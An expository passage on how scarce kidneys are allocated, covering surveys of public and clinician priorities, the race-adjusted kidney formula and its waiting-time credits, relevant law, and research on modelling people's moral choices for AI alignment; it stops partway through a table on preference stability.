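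Lay people are more likely than doctors to consider waiting lists fair. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, asked 1,267 people in Switzerland how to divide 100 kidneys among 500 patients. Respondents rated nine principles from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted 5 or more as "fair". Among lay people, 84% rated "sickest first" as fair and 70% the waiting list. Family doctors favoured prognosis most, with 80% supporting giving kidneys to those likely to survive longest, while 75% rated "sickest first" as fair. Their odds of rating the waiting list as fair were less than half those of lay people.

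Krütli and colleagues compared the ratings with a well-known article by the ethicist Govind Persad and colleagues, rather than surveying ethicists. Persad's group rejects both of the public's favourites. It argues that "sickest first" ignores how patients will do after treatment, and that it favours those who are sickest today over those who will be worse off later. The group would combine priority for the young, prognosis and a lottery. When the family doctors had to choose a single principle for kidneys, they most often chose a combination of this kind. Neither doctors nor lay people thought a lottery alone was fair, but they were asked about drawing lots among all 500 patients, so their answers are weak evidence about using a lottery to break ties.

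Waiting time is also a convenient unit for comparing other characteristics. In the main British survey, 908 patients and 113 health professionals each made nine choices between two possible recipients. Clark and colleagues then calculated how many extra years of waiting would balance each difference between the recipients.

| Advantage of one recipient over the other | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
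| One more dependent | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
| One year younger | 0.16 years | 0.48 years |
| One percentage point better kidney survival, from a closer tissue match | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| Moderate rather than severe disease affecting life expectancy | 15.3 years | 19.4 years |

These exchange rates are rough. The model predicted 63% of the choices, compared with about half by guessing, and most of the patients had volunteered after seeing a leaflet in a kidney charity's newsletter.

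### Age

The two main reasons for favouring younger patients are that they gain more years from a kidney and that fairness means giving people a more equal share of life. These reasons can conflict. Suppose a kidney would give 15 more years to a 25-year-old with another illness, or 20 more years to an otherwise healthy 50-year-old. The 50-year-old would gain more years, but the 25-year-old would have a much shorter life even with the kidney.

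An older patient can object that they want to go on living as much as anyone, and that ranking them lower for their age is discrimination. Defenders of age rules often answer that age differs from race or sex because everyone is young before they are old. A rule that favours the young could therefore treat people equally over their whole lives. That answer is weaker when the rule is new, since a 65-year-old whose kidneys fail a year after it starts is ranked lower without ever having benefited from the rule when young.

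Professionals give age much more weight than patients do. At the rates Clark and colleagues found, being 20 rather than 65 was worth about seven years of waiting to patients and about 22 years to professionals. The Swiss family doctors' odds of rating "youngest first" as fair were nearly three times those of lay people.

Tong, Jan and colleagues (2012), in *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation*, held six discussion groups with 37 Australians who were on dialysis or had a transplant, and asked them to rank the criteria they had discussed. Age came fifth of 23, after tissue match, waiting time, urgency and the chance of surviving surgery. A high rank meant that age should count, but did not show whether younger or older patients should have priority. In discussion, most participants favoured younger patients in principle, but a few older people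 on dialysis said they would not give up a kidney to a younger patient who had waited less, because they expected fewer chances of another offer.

### Drinking and other risky behaviour

Philosophical arguments for counting responsibility often draw on luck egalitarianism. Shaw's *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health* describes this as the view that inequalities due purely to luck are unjust, while those that reflect responsible choices can be justified. On this view, if two patients need the same kidney and only one took a known risk with their health, the other should have priority. Such a policy might also encourage people to live more healthily.

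Critics reply that addiction, poverty and upbringing shape how people drink, and that a doctor can't tell how freely someone chose. They add that withholding a kidney on these grounds punishes the patient without a trial. Defenders answer that choosing between patients is different from punishing one of them, since nobody would deny a heavy drinker a kidney that no one else needed. This answers the objection about punishment, but the hospital still has to decide who was responsible for their drinking, and a patient could die if it decides wrongly.

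A patient's drinking can also matter apart from any blame, because the transplant will do less good if the drinking is likely to continue and damage the new kidney. Three of the researchers behind the American kidney survey later worked on two experiments, again with Mechanical Turk workers, that helped to separate this reason from blame.

In the first, 188 participants read about a patient who lost out on a kidney because of past drinking, drug use, smoking or unhealthy eating. The patient stopped after the diagnosis in one version and carried on in the other. On average, 74% of participants held the patient responsible for not getting a kidney when the patient carried on, compared with 48% when the patient stopped. Stopping made little difference to how responsible participants thought the patient was for the earlier behaviour or the disease.

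The second experiment told 445 participants that the patient had stopped, was unlikely to relapse and had the same prospects as a rival who had never behaved that way. Participants could choose either patient or let chance decide. The researchers varied what both patients had known about the risk to their kidneys. These are the choices for drinking:

| What the patients knew about the risk | Kidney to the rival | Kidney to the former drinker | Decide at random |
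|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it | 70% | 7% | 24% |
| Did not know, but could easily have found out | 68% | 4% | 28% |
| Did not know and had no easy way to find out | 62% | 1% | 37% |

Participants blamed the former drinker more for missing out if the drinker had known the risk. Their choice of recipient depended instead on whether the drinker could easily have found out. But 62% still chose the other patient when the drinker could not easily have found out, so responsibility for a foreseeable harm explains only a small part of the preference. Some participants may have disapproved of heavy drinking, or doubted that the patient would stay sober. On average, though, participants neither agreed nor disagreed that deciding on the basis of the drinking would be unfair.

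In the Swiss survey, lay people and family doctors were also split over whether behaviour should count in allocating kidneys, and support was higher among respondents further to the political right. Many of the Australian patients strongly opposed giving kidneys to people who ignored medical advice or kept smoking, drinking heavily or using drugs. They saw this as unfair to others on dialysis and disrespectful to the donor's family. A few admitted that they had given up smoking or unhealthy food only after their own transplants.

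### Dependents, work and criminal records

A kidney for a parent of young children also helps the children, so counting dependents can be defended as counting everyone who benefits. The objection is that this makes a patient's claim depend on their usefulness to others, and that some people without children may have wanted them. Respondents in Clark and colleagues' pilot thought dependents should count but wanted to include adults, such as a disabled relative. In the main survey, patients gave having four dependents the same weight as nearly six years of waiting. The Australian groups did not agree on this, and some participants said nothing could justify penalizing people without young dependents.

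The case for counting work is similar, because a patient who returns to a job supports others and pays taxes. But kidney failure forces many people to stop working, so counting work would penalize patients for the effects of their disease. The argument for giving priority to essential workers in an emergency is better, because a nurse who recovers can treat other patients. Even then, only 44% of the Swiss family doctors thought it fair to favour such workers for hospital beds during a severe flu epidemic.

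People who would count a criminal record usually argue that someone who has seriously harmed others deserves a scarce kidney less than someone who has not. Opponents argue that courts set the punishment for a crime and a transplant authority should not add to it. Convictions also depend on where the police look for crime, so two people who did the same thing may have different records. In the American survey of acceptable characteristics, too few people mentioned criminal records to show what the public thinks.

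### How an omitted characteristic still affects the result

All the Australian patients agreed that race, sex and religion should not count. A characteristic left out of the algorithm can still affect who gets priority, because other facts about a patient are correlated with it. Suppose a rule gives 100 points to patients with a job, and 60% of patients in one ethnic group are employed, compared with 45% in another. Patients in the first group get 15 more points on average, although the software has no data on ethnicity.

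In Britain, giving priority to close tissue matches put patients from ethnic minorities at a disadvantage. Common tissue types differ between ethnic groups, and people from minorities donate fewer organs, so these patients are less likely to find a close match. Britain reduced that priority in 2006, partly for this reason. In Clark and colleagues' survey, white patients thought a one-point improvement in kidney survival from a better match was worth 1.5 years of waiting, while the 96 patients from ethnic minorities gave the improvement no significant weight.

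Weights learned from surveys can also reflect a characteristic the survey left out. Respondents who read only that a patient is raising two small children may picture someone about 35. The weight for raising children will then include some of their preference for younger patients, and the algorithm will apply that same weight to a grandfather raising two grandchildren.

A characteristic left out of an algorithm may also affect which patients reach it. Tong and colleagues note that allocation rules avoid explicit judgements about who deserves a kidney, but that such judgements may influence which patients doctors put on the waiting list. In separate interviews, 25 kidney specialists from 15 Australian centres said they wanted to avoid value judgements, but also felt they had to protect their centre's reputation by selecting "good" patients. They did not want to be responsible for weighing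 the benefit to society, and thought policymakers and the community should do it.

### A kidney formula that included race

For years, formulas used before patients reached the American waiting list in effect ranked Black patients lower, although the list itself gave no points for race. Doctors estimate how well kidneys work from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. A patient who is not on dialysis starts to earn waiting time when the estimate falls to 20. Two widely used formulas raised the estimate for Black patients by multiplying it by 1.159 or 1.210, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026).

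A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 therefore had a recorded score of 20.9 under the first formula and did not qualify. Their unadjusted estimate had to fall to 17.3 instead of 20, which delayed them by about 11 months if it was falling by three points a year. DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* reports a study of medical records that found a median delay of half a year. Because the allocation algorithm ranked patients largely by waiting time, the race adjustment affected their ranking even though the algorithm did not use race itself.

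OPTN banned race-adjusted formulas for transplant purposes in July 2022. From 5 January 2023 it also required hospitals to check every Black patient on their kidney lists. If old laboratory results showed that a patient would have qualified sooner without the adjustment, the hospital had to apply to have the lost time credited, as UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* explains. Hospitals had to use race to find the patients whom the race-adjusted formulas had delayed, which they could not have done if race had been deleted from their records.

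Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the policy began in a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. They used records of 181,314 candidates, of whom 56,344 were Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credits totaling 51,061 years, with a median of 1.7 years. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy started (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), and the rate for everyone else did not change significantly. Both rates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month, so Black candidates kept their relative gain. According to AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test*, 7,484 of the patients with credits received a kidney during the study.

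The main objection appeared before these results were known, in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. The article argued that Black patients tend to have more muscle, and therefore more creatinine, at the same level of kidney function, so the old adjustment was accurate and the new formula is less so. On this view, the credit gives Black patients waiting time they had not lost and makes others wait longer. The article cited estimates that roughly 70,000 Black patients could benefit, more than three times the number who had received credits by mid-2025.

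Neither formula is clearly more accurate. Compared with direct measurements, the old formula tended to overestimate Black patients' kidney function, and its 2021 replacement tends to underestimate it. The choice therefore depends partly on whether it is worse to start a patient's waiting time too late or too early. A waiting-time credit also assumes that the patient would have joined the list as soon as they qualified, but many patients of every race join later.

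Some other patients probably waited longer because of the credit, since it moves people up the list without adding any kidneys. The study does not rule this out. The extra waiting would have been spread over more than twice as many candidates, at a time when the total number of transplants was rising. Supporters of the policy can accept this and still argue that the patients who were overtaken had been ahead only because the old formula held others back.

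The credits also missed many Black patients. Hospitals needed old test results, and people who had seen doctors regularly were more likely to have them. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that of 274 eligible patients at one hospital, 109 received credits and 104 could not because the necessary laboratory records were missing. Glasgow (2026) reports in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* that 32% of Black candidates' listings nationwide received a credit in the policy's first year. Some of the others may never have been delayed, but a policy meant to correct one unfair disadvantage depended on access to care, which is itself unequal.

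The records study found that even without the adjustment, a uniform cut-off of 20 gives Black and Hispanic patients less opportunity to join the list, probably because their kidneys tend to fail faster after reaching it.

Race also affected the supply of kidneys, because the donor quality score rated kidneys from Black donors as poorer. In June 2024, OPTN's board voted to remove race from that score. In *New Policy Will Remove Race, Improve Equity in Transplantation* (2024), the National Kidney Foundation and American Society of Nephrology expected hospitals to find more kidneys acceptable as a result.

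### What anti-discrimination law allows

American federal law is stricter about race than about age. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which includes almost all transplant hospitals, so an allocator could not give patients points for being white. Rules that are neutral on paper but have unequal effects are harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination.

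The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 also covers federally funded programs, but it lets them take age into account where this is necessary for their normal operation or for a goal set by statute. Under the health department's regulations, age must stand in for another characteristic that the program needs to measure, it must be a reasonable measure of that characteristic, and measuring the characteristic directly for each person must be impractical. A survival estimate that includes age has a plausible defence under this test, because nobody can directly observe how long a patient will live. A rule that favours the young because they have lived fewer years would be harder to defend, since age would be the reason itself rather than evidence of something else.

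These laws generally do not prohibit discrimination against people because they have no dependents, are out of work or have a criminal record. But federal transplant regulations require allocation policies to be based on sound medical judgement and to seek the best use of organs, which leaves little room for considering a patient's criminal record. Drinking is more complicated because alcoholism can count as a disability under federal law.

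Swiss law lists what may count. Krütli and colleagues describe the 2016 version of the regulation, which puts patients in immediate danger of death first and those with the greatest expected medical benefit second. If patients are still tied, the criteria are tissue match and waiting time, including extra waiting caused by blood type. The list does not include dependents, work or past behaviour.

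The credit for Black patients is in tension with the American government's current position. In a 2026 rule on payments to transplant hospitals, the federal agency that runs Medicare wrote that allocation decisions "should not be made on the basis of race" (quoted in The Federalist, 2026). The credit depends on race, although its purpose is to undo the effect of an earlier calculation that also used race. The credit was still in force in June 2026.

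In July 2026 a patient filed a proposed class action over the original formula in Washington state against UNOS and a Seattle hospital operator (Riley, *Organ Network, Hospital Sued Over Racial Kidney Criteria*, 2026). UNOS asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores (Riley, *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*, 2026). If the court accepts that defence, an organization that ranks patients could avoid liability for a racial adjustment in the scores it relies on, as long as someone else calculated them.

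## How people decide between patients, and what simple models miss

Once an authority has decided which characteristics may count, a model must combine them into a judgement about each patient. Most models learned from survey choices do this by adding, much as the composite allocation score for lungs does. They multiply each characteristic by a fixed weight and sum the results. The patient with the higher total should get the kidney. This assumes that every extra unit of a characteristic counts the same, so a second child adds as much to a patient's claim as the first. It also assumes that the weight of one characteristic doesn't depend on the others, so a child adds as much to the claim of a 70-year-old as to that of a 30-year-old. The attribute-based scores of Freedman and colleagues multiply factors instead, but this is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so they share the second assumption.

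A committee can read the weights in an additive model, and a few dozen answers may be enough to estimate them. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that if researchers assume only that a person never minds having more of a good outcome, the number of comparisons they need to find the best policy can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Some simplification is therefore unavoidable, but an additive model may be the wrong choice.

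### What twenty people said about their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public online between January and July 2024 and asked them to explain their choices aloud. Each participant imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys, said which patient characteristics should count, and then chose between two patients three times. The first comparison set two characteristics that the participant had called relevant against each other. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone, and the researchers picked them because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them. The interviewees also disagreed on these two, splitting 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

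Ten of the 20 interviewees used a threshold or some other rule that a fixed weight per unit can't express. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them said the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent, and didn't want to weigh one against the other. Four counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

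Several participants ignored small differences before deciding. One disregarded a two-year gap in waiting time and decided based on the five-year gap in expected benefit. For others, the importance of one characteristic depended on the rest. Two thought dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough for the children to be young too. Another gave waiting time more weight in the third comparison than in the second, because the patients in the third seemed more similar in every other way.

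When a choice was hard, eight participants relied on a single characteristic and four gave each patient points. One participant compared years of life gained and considered dependents only if the years were close. Another gave the first patient three points, for dependents, years of life and a normal weight, and the second patient two points, for working hours and time on the list. A third thought the pros and cons cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longer.

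The interviewers also described five strategies and asked participants how well each one matched the way they decided: going with one's gut, choosing the option one would regret least, choosing the most satisfying option, following a series of if-then rules, and giving each characteristic a priority weight. Most participants chose the weights as the best match, but when asked what their weights were, they could say only which characteristics mattered more. This partly supports models that add up weighted characteristics. Most participants thought weighting described how they decide, but they could report only an order of importance, which isn't enough to determine the weights.

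Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but later relied on them as a sign of quality of life. Two reversed their view of dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answer.

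Thirteen participants thought AI could help with these decisions, for example by filtering patients according to criteria set by experts. Seventeen wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. One hoped that following a computer's answer would spare people guilt, while another was frightened by the thought of a decision made without empathy.

The sample was small, leaned liberal and included nobody over 53, so the counts are poor estimates of how common each rule is among Americans. The interviews also cannot establish that the reasons people gave were the ones that produced their choices. They do show that people who seem to be answering the same survey question may be deciding in quite different ways.

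### Three ways to choose between two patients

The differences matter because the rules can select different patients even when they rest on the same priorities. Suppose someone ranks the characteristics below in order of importance and gives them the points shown.

| | Ellen | Paul | Points | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 14 | 12 | 4 per year | Ellen, by 8 |
| Dependents | 0 | 2 | 3 each | Paul, by 6 |
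| Years waiting | 2 | 7 | 1 per year | Paul, by 5 |
| Drinks a day | 0 | 2 | −1 each | Ellen, by 2 |

Adding the points favours Paul by 11 to 10. If we count the characteristics that favour each patient, they tie at two each. Deciding by the most important characteristic gives the kidney to Ellen, who would gain more years. Psychologists call the last two rules heuristics, shortcuts that ignore some information to make a decision easier.

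How a person treats each characteristic before combining them can matter more than how they combine them. If any number of dependents earns 3 points, Paul's advantage on dependents falls from 6 to 3, and adding the points now favours Ellen by 10 to 8. If the person instead ignores any gap of less than five years in life gained, Paul wins under all three rules. He leads by 11 to 2 on points, by two characteristics to one, and on dependents, which become the most important remaining difference.

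Counting the features that favor each patient can also produce circular preferences. Suppose patient A would gain 20 years, has one dependent and has waited two years. Patient B would gain 15 years, has no dependents and has waited six years, and patient C would gain 10 years, has two dependents and has waited four years. A beats B on years gained and dependents, B beats C on years gained and waiting time, and C beats A on dependents and waiting time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so an exchange that needs one weight per patient can't follow the rule.

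### Editing the characteristics before combining them

Cyrus Cousins and five of the researchers from the interview study built a model with room for some of these habits. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, revised in 2026, splits a decision into two stages. In the first, the decider edits each characteristic, for instance by ignoring it, turning it into a yes or no, or giving less credit for each further year. In the second, the decider combines the edited values and compares the patients. The main version of the model is

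$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i h_i(a_i) - \sum_i h_i(b_i)\Big).$$

$a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two patients' values on characteristic $i$, and $h_i$ is the editing rule for that characteristic, learned from the person's choices. The S-shaped curve $\sigma$ turns the difference between the patients' totals into a probability, which is one half when the totals are equal. If every $h_i$ is a straight line, the model reduces to adding fixed weights. If someone cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many, $h$ is 0 for none and the same positive number for one, two or more. One characteristic can also determine which editing rules apply to the others, so years of life might count differently for patients with and without dependents.

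Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few axioms, which are properties that they think a reasonable way of choosing should have:

- Swapping the order in which the patients appear doesn't change the chance of choosing either one.
- The chance of choosing A over C follows from the chance of choosing A over B and the chance of choosing B over C.
- For any patient and any probability short of certainty, there could be another patient against whom the first would win with that probability.
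- The effect of changing two characteristics together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

The first three axioms together imply that every patient has a single score and that only the gap between two patients' scores matters. The fourth makes the score a sum of the patient's characteristics, each edited separately. A looser version of the fourth axiom exempts the characteristics that set the context for the others. The third axiom is a technical condition that the proof needs. The second has more moral content, because it rules out people who prefer patient A to B, B to C, and C to A.

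These axioms leave out some of what the interviewees described. A person who ignores small gaps is editing the difference between two patients, but $h_i$ edits each patient's value separately, so even this more flexible model can't represent everyone. The restriction does suit a kidney exchange, which needs a weight for each patient before it is clear who is competing with whom.

To test it, the researchers used data from people who chose between kidney patients 60 times a day for ten days. Fifteen people saw each patient's dependents, decades of life gained, drinking and violent crimes. Another 40 saw elderly dependents, years of life gained, years waiting, working hours and obesity. The researchers fitted a separate model to 70% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. They also simulated five deciders who followed rules like those from the interviews. The table shows how often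 several kinds of model predicted the choices correctly.

| Model | First group | Second group | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Fixed weights (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Bradley-Terry, with scores from a neural network | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
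| Decision tree (a chain of if-then questions) | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, editing the characteristics first barely improved on fixed weights. The gain was one percentage point in the second group and nothing in the first, with standard deviations of about five or six points. It was clear only for the simulated deciders, which the researchers had programmed to use thresholds and similar rules. Perhaps the real participants rarely used such rules, or the rules seldom affected their choices. The survey may also have made such rules hard to detect, since most characteristics took only three values.

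The two-stage model beat both fixed weights and a neural network for every simulated decider except the one who simply counted characteristics. The second axiom probably explains this exception, because counting can lead someone to prefer patient A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The two-stage model's other advantage is that its curves can show how someone decides. For one participant in the first group, years of life gained counted only when the patient had no dependents, and the first dependent mattered much more than the second. A model with fixed weights showed only that dependents and drinking mattered most and that past crimes hardly mattered. The two-stage model correctly predicted 78% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for fixed weights and 70% for a decision tree. Nobody has yet tested whether participants would agree that such curves describe how they decide.

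### Choosing the next question

Fitting a separate model to each person requires many answers from that person, and few people will make 600 choices. Active learning reduces the number by choosing each question for what its answer is likely to reveal. It avoids questions whose answers are almost certain in advance, which a random survey also includes. Zilberstein and colleagues used this method to narrow down the weights behind people's views on heart transplants.

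The method's reliance on earlier answers is also its weakness. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argued that moral judgements may violate three of its assumptions: that the person's preferences stay the same throughout, that the researchers have chosen the right type of model, and that the answers aren't too noisy. On the choice of model, they cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, whose 1988 article *The Additive Fallacy* used contrasting cases to argue that the moral status of an act isn't always a sum of separate factors, since the weight of one can depend on another. In the ten-day study, many people's weights shifted from one session to the next, which calls into question the assumptions about stable preferences and noise.

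The researchers tested the argument on simulated people, 50 in each setting, who weighed 3 to 15 characteristics and answered up to 50 questions. One active method chose the pair closest to its current dividing line between the two answers. The other, a Bayesian method, tracked how plausible different preferences were and chose the question that would most reduce its uncertainty. They compared both methods with random questions by checking how well the resulting models predicted 1,000 new choices.

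Some simulated people changed their preferences partway through, for example by dropping all but their most important characteristic or by switching to entirely new weights. With five characteristics, the Bayesian method still worked well. When people simplified their preferences after ten questions, it overtook random questioning within about ten more. With ten characteristics and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because they kept choosing questions based on detailed estimates of the person's old preferences.

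Fitting the wrong type of model removed most of the Bayesian method's advantage over random questions without doing much harm. When simulated people followed if-then rules but the fitted model used fixed weights, the Bayesian method was slightly better than random questions with many characteristics and similar or worse with few. It kept an advantage when only a few characteristics interacted. When simulated people used information that the survey left out, every method became less accurate and the gap between them shrank.

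The effect of noise depended on its source. If people had steady weights but sometimes made mistakes when two patients were nearly equal, the Bayesian method still learned faster, even with a lot of noise. If the weights themselves changed from one question to the next, active learning gave almost no advantage. A researcher who sees only inconsistent answers can't easily tell which kind of noise caused them.

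Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies such as discarding the first answers, giving recent ones more weight, or using a model that allows characteristics to interact. Most of these require knowing in advance which problem to expect. The researchers also simulated the participants and designed their changes of mind, so the results show how active learning can fail but not how often it does.

### A test with COVID-19 patients

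The best evidence in favour of active learning comes from real people choosing rules for triage, the task of deciding who gets scarce treatment first. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested a method from Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, who had developed it with a homeless services agency's housing policy as their example. The method assumes fixed weights but allows for some error in people's answers. It keeps the set $U$ of all weights $u$ that fit the answers so far, within that allowance, and recommends the policy $x$ that solves

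$$\max_{x} \; \min_{u \in U} \; u \cdot x.$$

The inner part finds the weights in $U$ under which a policy looks worst to the person, and the outer part picks the policy whose worst case is best. The method chooses each question to raise that worst case as much as possible, even if the answer is unhelpful, so it doesn't ask about distinctions that wouldn't affect the recommendation.

Johnston and colleagues simulated 25 policies for allocating critical-care beds, using British data from April to July 2020. Each policy ranked patients by age and days waiting. The participants, 193 Mechanical Turk workers, saw the policies' results, including life-years saved, overall survival, and each of six age groups' chances of survival and of getting a bed. Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten random ones, and the order of the two sets varied between participants.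 Three short puzzles separated the sets, to stop the first from influencing the second. The last question asked participants to compare the policies that their two sets of answers had led to, without knowing which was which.

Of the 155 people who preferred one policy, 94 chose the one from the robust method and 61 the one from random questions. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Another 38 people were indifferent, in some cases because both sets of questions had led to the same policy.

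This is a real advantage after only ten questions, especially since each policy had 16 features, more than in any of the simulations by Keswani and colleagues. But the task was easier in one respect, because the method only had to pick a good policy from a list of 25, and many different weights would lead to the same pick. The simulations tested how well a model predicted choices in general. The experiment also took only six and a half minutes on average, so participants had little time to change their minds.

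Its result is modest, since about two in five of those with a preference chose the policy recommended from random questions. The researchers don't claim that either recommendation was anyone's favourite among the 25 policies. About half the participants said they worked in health care, and the others may have known little about critical care.

Newer methods may handle inconsistent answers better. In simulations with noise, a method Zilberstein and colleagues built for heart transplants had 30% less error than another method that needs about as few questions. But it too assumes fixed weights, so better questions wouldn't help it represent someone who uses thresholds.

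### Predicting choices without the reasons

Fixed weights predict about nine in ten choices in the kidney data, which may be enough for an exchange that uses priorities only to break ties. Such an exchange needs to know which patient comes first, and can usually ignore how the respondents arrived at that order. Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for something like an online recommendation, but they think kidney allocation needs more. There is no correct answer to check a prediction against, they argue, and people can judge the model only by examining its decision process.

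A model that misrepresents how people decide can also fail on patients unlike those in the survey. The patients in the ten-day study had at most two dependents. Under the points in the example above, a patient with six dependents would get 18 points for them, the same as for four and a half extra years of life. Someone who considers only whether a patient has dependents would give 3. These two rules may be hard to tell apart from the survey answers.

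The same weight can also reflect different moral views. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed saw drinking as a risk to the new kidney, while others blamed the patient for it. A model fitted to either group would subtract points for drinking, even if the patient had stopped for good and only blame remained as a reason for the penalty.

Other priorities concern the whole pattern of allocation. Someone may want men and women to receive kidneys at equal rates, so their answer about one man and one woman depends on who gets all the other kidneys. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the strongest priorities of this kind cannot be detected from answers about single pairs. A model could then predict all of a person's answers and still produce an allocation the person would reject as unfair. Asking about the results of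 whole policies, as the triage and heart transplant studies did, avoids this problem if the results include the rates people care about.

An algorithm arguably shouldn't copy people's reasoning too closely. Some shortcuts, such as ignoring a two-year difference, only save effort, and a computer doesn't need them. People may also invent reasons for choices they made on instinct. But a rule that looks like a shortcut can express a moral view, as it did for the participant who refused to weigh one child's suffering against two children's. Choices alone don't show whether a person's rule saves effort or expresses a moral view. The axioms behind the two-stage model don't show this either, because they describe how people might want to decide under ideal conditions.

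Both groups of researchers propose asking people directly. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining large surveys with short interviews, and Flanigan and Si would have people state their priorities first and then use those to interpret their choices. Either approach costs more than a survey, but it lets people correct the model. For example, an interviewer could remind the participant who ruled out working hours that they later relied on them, and ask which view the algorithm should follow.

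## Judgements that change and people who decline to choose

A survey that asks each question once can't show whether people would give the same answer again. Most kidney surveys, including the one behind Freedman and colleagues' scores, also make people pick one of two patients, so they can't show who would rather not choose. Researchers have since repeated the questions and, in separate surveys, let people leave the decision to a coin flip.

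### The same cases over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, repeating some cases in every session. The study groups were small. Participants almost always gave the same answer on easy cases but changed their answer on controversial ones about 10 to 18% of the time.

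The researchers tested three possible reasons why people changed their answers and found clear support for only one, that the choice was close for them. Carelessness alone would not produce this pattern, because someone who clicks without reading would also change their answers in easy cases.

A gradual shift in priorities is harder to establish. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of cases. For someone who followed one fixed rule throughout, the models would have agreed on only about 88%, because a model fitted to a limited number of answers is never exact. So more than half of the disagreement would have appeared even if nobody's priorities had changed.

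### How often 404 people changed their answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version. About 1,400 people took part, and the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Sessions were about two days apart and took 22 minutes on average. In each, participants made 60 choices between patients described by eight characteristics. Six cases appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' sides and the order of the characteristics so that people would not recognise the repeated cases.

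The six cases differed in how many trade-offs they involved. In one case of medium difficulty, patient A has no children, does not drink, has no convictions and is obese. Patient B has three children, one drink a day and two convictions for violent crimes, and is of normal weight. Two of these differences favour A and two favour B, and the patients' other four characteristics are the same.

For each person and each repeated case, the researchers calculated response stability:

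$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person gave their most frequent answer}}{\text{times the person saw the case}}$$

A participant who finishes all five sessions sees the case ten times. If they choose A eight times and B twice, their response stability is 0.8, and they count as having changed their answer 20% of the time.

On average, participants changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. That is more inconsistency than it may seem. For the participant who chose A eight times out of ten, 16 of the 45 possible pairs of answers disagree, so two surveys that each asked once would contradict each other more than a third of the time. The measure also can't fall below 0.5. Someone who guessed at every showing would score about 0.62 over ten showings and 0.66 over six, which would count as changing answers 34 to 38% of the time. The 20% rate on the least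 stable case is more than half of what guessing would produce.

Participants were most consistent on the two cases that Keswani and colleagues designed to have the fewest trade-offs. In each, seven characteristics were meant to favour one patient and one the other, though one of the cases splits six to two in the published list. Participants changed their answers more often when the weights they gave to the characteristics put the two patients nearly level, and when their choices depended on many characteristics. They also changed slow answers somewhat more often than quick ones, which suggests that hesitation explains the changes better than haste does.

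### Models that drift apart

A person can also change how they decide without reversing any of the six repeated answers. To detect this, the researchers fitted a fixed-weight model to each session's 60 answers and had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is the models' agreement, corrected for chance:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

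Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of comparisons on which the two models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Identical models have a model stability of 1, while two models that agree on 80% of comparisons when chance would give 50% have a stability of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.12). To see who was changing, Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on both measures.

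| Repeated answers | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few characteristics, then on fewer |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more characteristics, then narrowed down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many, with little change in their weights |
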